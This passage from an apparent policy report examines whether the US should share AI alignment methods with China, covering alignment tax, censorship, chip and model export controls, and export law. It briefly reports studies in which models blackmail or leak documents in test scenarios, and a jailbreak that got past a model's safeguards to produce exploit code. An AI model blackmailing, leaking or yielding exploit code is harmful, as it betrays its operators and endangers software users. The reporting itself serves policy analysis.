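These numbers compare different models, though, so they do not directly measure a capability externality. A government considering whether to share a technique needs to know how it changes a single model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how good a model's stated probabilities are. It can be a fair way to compare two techniques on the same model, but across different language models it mostly measures accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5%. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability and hidden backdoors, because those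 fields had no established benchmarks.

Results for newer models are less clear. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, using two tests of knowledge to measure capability. Models that scored higher on these tests completed more customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60 (60% on the scale used above). They were less safe in invented scenarios that gave them a reason to blackmail someone or leak documents, with a correlation of −0.44. But when the researchers widened the sample to 40 models, this second correlation weakened to −0.16, while the correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Chance could explain these changes, so it is unclear whether newer models really differ.

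An apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared when Wang and colleagues looked at 18 models. Small samples can mislead badly here, so the exact percentages from 2024 also deserve some suspicion.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one developer to another, though they do not claim to know why. If the developers' training methods are part of the reason, a state could share some of what makes a model safe without sharing much of what makes it capable. Similarly, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety training made agents less vulnerable by substantially more than greater capability alone would predict.

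Studies that compare a model before and after alignment training often find a loss of ability, known as the alignment tax or safety tax. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's original RLHF models did worse on some public language tests, and OpenAI reduced the loss by mixing in some of the original training text. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models to reason made them less safe, and that safety training repaired this but made them worse at reasoning. The method in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds specially written text to a model's ordinary training data, had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

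*Alignment Pretraining* observes that developers are more likely to use a safety technique when its tax is low, meaning that it takes little effort and barely reduces a model's ability. For a government that fears strengthening its rival, techniques with a high tax seem safest to share, but they may also be the ones the rival doesn't use.

These studies may also miss what a rival would gain. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) checked for side effects only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. Such checks are meant to catch damage, and alignment can bring benefits they don't measure. For example, OpenAI's RLHF training slightly lowered scores on standard tests, but people strongly preferred the trained models' answers, which is very valuable to a company selling a chatbot.

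### Sheehan's rule of thumb

In July 2026, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much capability it adds. His example in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) is a technique that would make a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", which Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt. He thinks methods of testing for dangerous new abilities could be among the most valuable things to share. But testing for an ability can be close to building it, and if the details prove too risky to share, the two sides can discuss their general approach to testing instead.

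In the earlier example, in which the rival's AI threatens 10 units of harm, a technique that made it 25% safer would prevent 2.5 units. Sharing the technique would benefit the home country as long as its loss from the rival becoming 2% more capable was less than 2.5 units. If the rival responded by deploying a third more AI, the harm would go back up to 10 units.

Nobody can yet say what "25 percent safer" means. Wang and colleagues ranked the same 18 models on several safety tests and got different orders. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B came first for not carrying out harmful tasks, but last for recognising that a harmless record of an AI agent's work was harmless. The first test counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it isn't capable of doing the task. A negotiator could pick whichever test made a technique's safety benefit look large compared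 with the capability it would give away.

Sheehan's rule is still useful in clear cases. A test for deception that adds nothing to a model's abilities passes easily, and a collection of techniques for eliciting a model's hacking abilities fails. OpenAI's 2022 RLHF recipe would have been a hard case, because it greatly improved both usefulness and safety.

### Steering a model and censoring it

A method that makes a model do what its developer wants works for any developer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that Anthropic's researchers, when they introduced constitutional AI, acknowledged that the method would make it "easier to train pernicious systems". The two add that a malevolent government could force developers to use alignment techniques for its own purposes. Their main concern is future AI that surpasses humans, but they think a milder version of the problem may exist today.

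In China, the government's purposes include political control. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, who want Washington to compete harder over AI rules, describe how this works:

- China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, makes "values alignment" a basic principle of trustworthy AI and lists threats to "ideological safety" among the risks.
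- Rules from 2023 require models offered to the public to reflect "core socialist values".
- A technical standard, TC260-003, tells developers to check 4,000 items from each source of training data. If more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information, they must reject the source.

DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Researchers who ran copies on their own computers and removed the basic filters found that the models still reflected the Chinese government's positions. An American who helps a Chinese laboratory align its models may therefore also help it censor them.

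One reply is that Chinese developers already censor their models without help. Filtering training data requires no alignment technique, and the methods for teaching a model to refuse have been public for years. Withholding the next paper on RLHF would not make Chinese models answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown honestly, but it might leave them more likely to fail in ways that harm other countries. This reply is convincing for methods that are already widespread.

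That argument is weaker for methods that would make censorship more effective. TC260-003 tells developers to suspend users who keep trying to get forbidden answers, which suggests that models do not always refuse. Robustness research, which looked like one of the safest things to share, could make their refusals more reliable. A technique that stopped people from tricking a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent could also stop them from tricking it into discussing Tiananmen. That would harm Chinese users and people elsewhere who rely on Chinese open-weight models. The formula counts only harm to the home country, so a government that cares about harm to these users would have to add it to C.

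Testing tools can also help a censor. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has a safety benchmark with a category for "sensitive politics", and a general toolkit for running tests could run that benchmark. Tests for deception are less useful to a censor because they check whether a model is secretly working against its developers rather than what it will tell the public.

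## What do US export controls on chips, computing and models restrict?

Whatever alignment methods a laboratory has, it needs a great deal of computing power to build a frontier model. US export controls aim mainly at the chips that supply this power, and much less at models. In December 2026, these are the rules that matter most for China:

| What a company wants to do | Position in December 2026 |
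|---|---|
| Sell advanced AI chips to a buyer in China | It needs a licence. BIS decides case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and presumes refusal for stronger ones. |
| Supply chips to a data centre abroad that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | It has needed a licence since 19 November 2026. |
| Send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | It has needed a licence since 19 November 2026, unless the recipient belongs to a US company. |
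| Send the weights of a frontier model abroad | No control aimed specifically at weights is in force. |
| Let foreigners use a US model online | It normally needs no licence, but the Commerce Department demanded one for two Anthropic models in June 2026. |

Whether know-how such as an alignment technique needs a licence is a separate legal question.

### How a chip comes under control

Each entry on BIS's list of controlled items has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The main test is a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. TPP includes bit length because a chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long.

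Nvidia's H100, for example, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Either way, its TPP is about 15,800.

Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but US law still covers the chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods that foreign factories make with US technology. BIS has kept this rule in force worldwide for AI chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the November changes.

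### Four years of changing rules

BIS introduced the first broad controls, on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power close to today's TPP and could also exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, which it could sell in China without a licence. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

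A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for connection speed, which brought the H800 under control. It also added a test for a chip's performance per square millimetre and extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' operations in other countries.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to create a worldwide licensing system. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and added a control on model weights. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May the Trump administration announced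 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The rule then stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months.

Policy on direct sales to China changed several times in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to fall just outside the 2023 limits, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China anyway. By July the government had reversed that decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government.

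BIS turned the H200 announcement into a rule in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, and nearly seven times the computing performance of a chip Washington had blocked nine months earlier.

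### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent access to chips they could not buy. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was outside the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy H100s and let engineers in Shenzhen use them over the internet.

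A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. It is an "interim final" rule, which applies before the public has commented on it, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such an arrangement.

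The rule restricts the supply of chips to some data centres that rent them out, but it does not make the renting itself an export. A company needs a licence to export a covered chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country if it knows that the chip will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data centre can be anywhere abroad. Lawyers call this an end-use control because the need for a licence depends on what the buyer will do with the goods.

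Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, and Morrison Foerster's guide give the main terms:

- **Threshold.** Computing power is "significant" above 12,000,000 TPP, counted at one data centre or across "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if their operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
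- **Later changes.** If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips have arrived, it needs a licence then, even if its current owner had no part in the original sale.
- **Foreign products with US parts.** The EAR usually exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled US content. This control has no such exemption.
- **Recommender systems.** Online shops and social media companies can go on renting chips to choose what to show their users. BIS does not consider this the same kind of threat.
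- **Existing customers.** Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS will consider applications case by case, so it could approve some above the threshold. Exporters and data centres must find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, which may be difficult when a Chinese parent owns a customer through several layers of companies. Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over earlier rental deals, because BIS makes "contestable" statements in the rule about whether some of them were legal.

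### What the threshold amounts to

Dividing 12,000,000 by the TPP of an H100 or H200, about 15,830, gives 758 chips. The same calculation gives about 2,400 chips for the older A100 and about 330 for the newer B200.

A data centre in Japan could rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, because they total about 11.1 million TPP. It would need a licence to rent out 800, which total 12.7 million. Two linked data centres renting out 400 each would also need one, because their chips count together. If the two were not linked, each could apparently rent out 700 without a licence.

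A Chinese company could therefore split its work between separate data centres. This would suit running a finished model for many users, because different users' requests can run on separate chips. Training would be harder to split, because the chips that train a large model constantly exchange data.

Below the threshold, a company can still train a substantial model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. That run would take about five months on 758 chips, compared with two months on the 2,048 that DeepSeek used. Neither figure includes earlier experiments. A run of 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights, would take 758 H100s about ten years at 16-bit precision and 40% of their top speed. The threshold therefore makes it much harder to train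 the largest models on rented chips, but only slightly hinders research on modest models.

Another gap is remote access to chips that never leave the United States. The control applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not obviously cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. On 12 November, a group of senators urged the Commerce Department to deal with remote access, smuggling and the US subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress in June, would let BIS regulate remote access directly, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

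### Five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. US-owned companies are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep sending chips to its data centres in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

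The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing, and foreign companies that take part in it may be put on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would cut them off from US technology. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories abroad. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip, and some designers now have fewer ways to show that it is not.

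President Trump has described a harsher policy than the one in the regulations. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 20 November he told reporters the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries", because China would take them all, and promised "tremendous penalties". It adds that he gave no details and had not briefed officials. The published rule still allows data centres in other countries, though many need a licence. Beijing called the new controls "economic coercion".

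### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would amount to about 185 times the new rental threshold. The range is so wide because smuggling is done in secret, and smuggled chips could be either a minor or a major part of China's supply.

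The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that it made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. According to the Justice and Commerce departments, the investigation went as follows:

1. Commerce opened it in 2024, after spotting a possible diversion of chips.
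2. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records.
3. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police the same month.
4. The Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation.

Senior Democrats on two House committees want to know whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. They gave Commerce until 1 December 2026 to hand over documents. The Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials. The case shows why officials worried about data centres in Southeast Asia, but suspicion about one company is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

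Licensed sales may now matter more than smuggling. EconoTimes reported that the US had approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to US records, about six times the middle estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. But approved chips do not always reach a buyer, and the chips in the two totals may differ greatly in computing power.

### The control on model weights

If a state controls only chips, a rival could still obtain the weights of a finished model instead of training its own. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to prevent this by creating ECCN 4E091, an entry for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporting such weights to any country would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

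The entry covered only closed-weight models and exempted any less powerful than the best open-weight models. The control would therefore have narrowed as open-weight models improved.

This control would have affected the sharing of alignment work mostly when it involved a frontier model's weights. A US laboratory would have needed permission to send those weights to a Chinese institute for testing, but the entry did not cover a paper about how the laboratory had aligned the model.

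BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the entry on 19 November 2026. No export rule now specifically mentions model weights, though US companies still have strong commercial reasons to guard theirs.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government restricted two AI models more tightly than it restricts any AI chip. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The requirement covered foreigners in every country, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

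At 5:21 in the afternoon, Anthropic received a US government letter directing it to suspend foreign users' access to two models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not identify its foreign users in that time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

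The immediate cause was a jailbreak by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable's safeguards, found weaknesses in software and produced code that demonstrated how to exploit them. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the threat, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling it overstated.

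On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as crediting Anthropic with "significant progress". On 30 June, he lifted the requirement entirely for both models. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious use. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

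The order would also have obstructed safety work. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, would have needed a licence to continue, as would foreign safety researchers at Anthropic.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This letter was new in its breadth and in its use against a model.

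The letter cited as legal grounds a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which deals with military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about such users, but finds no precedent for using section 744.22 to require licences for all foreigners worldwide.

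It is also unclear whether access to a model is an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case that it is not, at least for foreigners inside the United States. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or code.

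Commerce could reply that access does give away some of the technology, because a rival can use a model's answers for distillation. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Users receive software as object code, the form that computers run, and a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The EAR still excludes object code from deemed exports, so the essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release either.

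This argument seems strong, but the sources that discuss it report no court ruling that settles it. In a letter dated 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce to explain its authority (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week after that, which made the question much less urgent. The November rule fits the narrower reading better, since it restricted the supply of chips and did not treat remote use as an export in itself.

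### What applies to models now

Neither Anthropic model has needed an export licence since 30 June, and BIS added no control on models in November. But in the letter that ended the restrictions, Commerce reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports the same condition. The letter did not define a breach or give the company a right to a hearing.

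In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that Washington has created a "de-facto licensing regime" and revealed "an effective kill switch" for US models. "Kill switch" is accurate for models that a company runs on its own computers, but not for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. The order itself did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, and a company that had checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving the American ones.

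The claim about licensing is harder to judge. An executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaims any mandatory licensing of new AI models, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that it does not mention export controls. Government requests can also have much the same effect as licences. OpenAI, for instance, first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers because the government had asked it to. The administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most capable models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress.

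Developers therefore have few public criteria for predicting whether a model will be subject to an order like the one in June, which Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called a "standardless export letter". Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead decide which technical features make a model dangerous and list them under 0Y521, a holding category for items that do not yet have a permanent entry. Developers would then know in advance when they needed a licence.

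## Is it legal to share a safety method across the US-China divide?

US law allows people to publish a safety method, even though anyone in China can then read it. Sharing one privately is usually legal too. The main exceptions are transfers to Chinese organisations on the Entity List, help for China's military intelligence, and know-how about something that BIS already controls, such as hacking tools. Chinese law is moving towards a similar position, but its secrecy rules are much vaguer.

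### What the EAR counts as technology

*Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, the Pentagon's export-control agency, defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula or a conversation. A method for training a language model easily fits this definition.

An alignment method does not necessarily need an export licence. Under the rule quoted in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, BIS controls know-how that is "required" for something on its control list. Elsewhere, the EAR limit this to know-how peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. The list no longer has an entry for frontier models or their weights, so a method for aligning one is hard to tie to any entry. Lawyers call unlisted items EAR99, and Americans can send them to most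 people in China without a licence.

Some safety work is closer to what BIS already controls, which includes know-how for developing "intrusion software" and for producing certain pathogens. So a guide to drawing out a model's hacking skills, or the answer key to a test about biological weapons, could need a licence even though a guide to RLHF would not.

A deemed export is the sharing of know-how with a foreigner inside the United States. It needs a licence only if sending the same know-how to that person's home country would need one. A conversation with a colleague can count, according to *Deemed Export*, guidance from SLAC, a national laboratory at Stanford. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* lists exemptions for permanent residents and some others, such as refugees.

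### Two exclusions and a limit

The EAR do not apply to most published information. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations, information is published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. This can happen through a website, a library or an open conference. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to people such as foreign co-authors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research also counts, if the sender intends it to become public once a journal or conference accepts it.

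The other exclusion covers the results of fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The researchers must intend to publish, but the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* adds that the work qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

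A company can also do fundamental research, but any result it decides to keep secret becomes subject to the EAR. This matters for frontier laboratories, which publish some of their alignment work and keep the rest private. The exclusion for fundamental research also covers only the results, not unpublished technology that someone provides so that the research can begin.

A separate rule limits what Americans may do, whatever information they use. The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires a US person to get a licence before performing any service that they know may assist military intelligence in China, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The rule's exclusion for published information applies only to its provisions on chipmaking, so an American who tutored a Chinese military-intelligence unit from public papers would probably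 need a licence.

In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed extending this rule to ordinary military users. As of August 2026, the regulation did not include this change.

### Posting an alignment paper

A researcher in California who posts a paper on a new way to detect deception needs no licence, and engineers at any Chinese company may read the paper and use the method. The same applies to code released with the paper. An employee of a private laboratory needs the employer's permission to publish, but that requirement comes from their contract.

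Under the rule on military intelligence, a researcher who posts a paper for the whole world does not seem to be performing a service for any of its readers, even though the researcher may well suspect that Chinese spies read the literature. A government that treated publication as a service would face a serious constitutional challenge.

### Emailing a training recipe to Beijing

Suppose the researcher emails an unpublished training recipe to a colleague in Beijing. If the two are writing a paper together that will include the recipe, the email falls within the exclusion for published information. The email is probably excluded too if the colleague is a university scientist doing fundamental research and the sender has submitted the recipe for publication or plans to.

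A safety method that a company intends to keep secret is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but no entry on the control list obviously covers it. An ordinary Chinese university could therefore probably receive it without a licence. The sender would face a greater risk under US trade-secret law, because taking an employer's secrets to benefit a foreign government can lead to prison.

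The uncertainty is greatest when publication plans change. Two academics may exchange a draft they intend to publish, and then one of them joins a company that wants the work kept private. Their earlier emails should be safe, because they intended to publish when they sent them, but later ones may not be. An investigator would have to work out what they intended at each point, and few researchers record this.

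### Sending a safety classifier's weights

A safety classifier is a model that flags dangerous requests or answers, and it is often much smaller than the model it protects. If its developer publishes the weights, they are outside the EAR, like any other published software or technology. If the developer shares them privately, they are subject to the EAR but probably classified as EAR99. Even the repealed control on weights would not have covered a typical classifier, which takes far less training than a frontier model.

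Whether model weights count as software or technology is unsettled. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the repealed entry in the technology section of its control list. The distinction affects foreign staff in the United States, because sharing technology with them can count as a "deemed export", whereas BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* excludes object code from that rule. When Commerce lifted its order against two Anthropic models in June 2026, it wrote that companies no longer needed a licence for a "deemed export" of them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. This wording suggests that Commerce does not treat a model simply as object code.

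It is harder to say whether a developer can legally share a classifier that detects content about biological weapons. The developer may have trained it on expert descriptions of how to make them, and someone might be able to recover some of that knowledge from the weights. It is unclear whether sending the weights would then legally count as sending the knowledge. A developer could reduce the risk by training the classifier only on published material.

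### Safety work at blacklisted organisations

The most important legal question about a private transfer is often who receives it. Several Chinese organisations on the Entity List do safety work or take part in international discussions of it:

- **Zhipu (Z.ai).** BIS listed ten Zhipu companies in January 2025, in a rule in the Federal Register (2025), for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that it had always developed AI to the "highest safety standards", according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big* business impact. It had also signed the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.
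- **The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).** This non-profit institute has hosted meetings between Chinese and Western safety researchers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses it of developing large models and chips for defence purposes. BAAI called the listing unjustified and said that its research was publicly accessible, as Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, reports.
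- **Huawei.** The company, some of whose staff help to write international safety reports, has been on the list since 2019.
- **Beihang University.** Its computer scientists publish on how to trick AI models and how to defend them.

The licence requirement for Zhipu and BAAI covers every item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Sharing an alignment method with either of them requires a licence even if sharing it with another Chinese laboratory would not, unless the method falls within an exclusion.

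DeepSeek may join them. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel had approved listing it but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. On 24 November, Commerce added seven companies suspected of diverting chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). One is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, but the action did not name Alibaba itself, which develops the Qwen models.

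### Testing a model with a listed institute

An Entity List entry restricts the transfer of items but does not forbid contact. An American researcher may meet BAAI's staff, listen to their findings and discuss published work with them. If the two sides test a model whose weights are public, use a public toolkit such as Inspect, and publish the results, they do not appear to need a licence under the text of the EAR, because everything the Americans supply is already public or will be.

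Real joint testing is usually more complicated. The Americans might bring unpublished test questions or private code, or suggest better settings during the test. If those contributions are subject to the EAR, each needs a licence that BIS would probably refuse. If the institute wanted to query a private US model over the internet, the parties would also face the unresolved dispute over whether access to a model is an export.

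The two sides could instead run the same public test separately and compare published results. This would avoid most of the legal risk but lose the practical advice that makes joint testing valuable.

The rule on military intelligence also makes it less certain that sharing is legal. BIS accused BAAI of working for defence, which is broader than military intelligence, so the accusation alone does not bring the institute under that rule. But an American tester who learned that a Chinese intelligence unit would use the results would need a licence, even if every document were public. If BIS had adopted its 2024 proposal, the same problem could have arisen with many more partners.

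Some universities tell their staff that the law is stricter than the EAR's text. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* says that the fundamental research exclusion does not cover collaborations with "listed prohibited or debarred parties". The EAR provision on fundamental research contains no such exception. The university may mean equipment and unpublished inputs, which do need a licence, or it may be deliberately cautious.

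### What the fight over encryption settled

In the early 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and tried to control its publication. The dispute that followed is the best guide to how far free-speech law would protect alignment research. In 1994, the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book that contained encryption source code, but refused to let him export a floppy disk with the same code.

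Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court sided with him, holding that source code could be speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so it never became binding precedent. In 2000 another appeals court held, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the US Constitution's First Amendment protects source code, but that the government could still regulate code because of what it does if there was a strong enough reason.

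By then the government was easing its controls. It relaxed the rules on publicly available source code in January 2000 and revised them again that October (Federal Register 2000). The Supreme Court never ruled on the question, and the EAR still set special conditions for published encryption software.

An alignment paper has at least as strong a claim to protection as Bernstein's code, since its purpose is to explain an idea. Code also has a good claim, but weights have a weaker one because people can't read billions of numbers as an argument, although a developer could reply that publishing them lets other scientists study the model. Speech law helps least with private work for a listed institute, which looks more like a service than a publication. A new control on publishing alignment methods would therefore be vulnerable in court, but a licence requirement for joint testing would probably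 survive.

### Sanctions and the NeurIPS dispute

The Treasury Department runs its own sanctions lists. The strictest list covers "specially designated nationals" (SDNs), with whom Americans may do almost no business. Other lists impose narrower limits. Megvii and CloudWalk, two Chinese AI companies, are on a list that bars Americans from investing in them but not from reading or reviewing their papers.

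The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, confused the two on 23 March 2026, when they published a handbook that linked to a broad database of sanctioned organisations. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the conference would reject papers from organisations in the database. Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026) reported that the China Association for Science and Technology accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange.

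The organisers reversed themselves four days after publishing the handbook. In an apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and acknowledged that the database went well beyond the restrictions NeurIPS had to follow. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the current policy, excludes only Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and people or institutions affiliated with them, on the grounds that peer review and publishing are "services". Researchers at most blacklisted Chinese AI companies can therefore submit papers.

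After the reversal, the main barrier to submission for many Chinese scientists came from within China. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the Chinese association still refused to count papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 when judging scientists' work. A Chinese scientist who had previously helped run the conference's reviewing said that many colleagues would not submit, for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" at home.

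### Grants, visas and the Wolf Amendment

US researchers who apply for federal grants must also disclose foreign appointments and funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars anyone who takes part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from receiving these grants. The Act generally leaves researchers free to publish and to attend international conferences.

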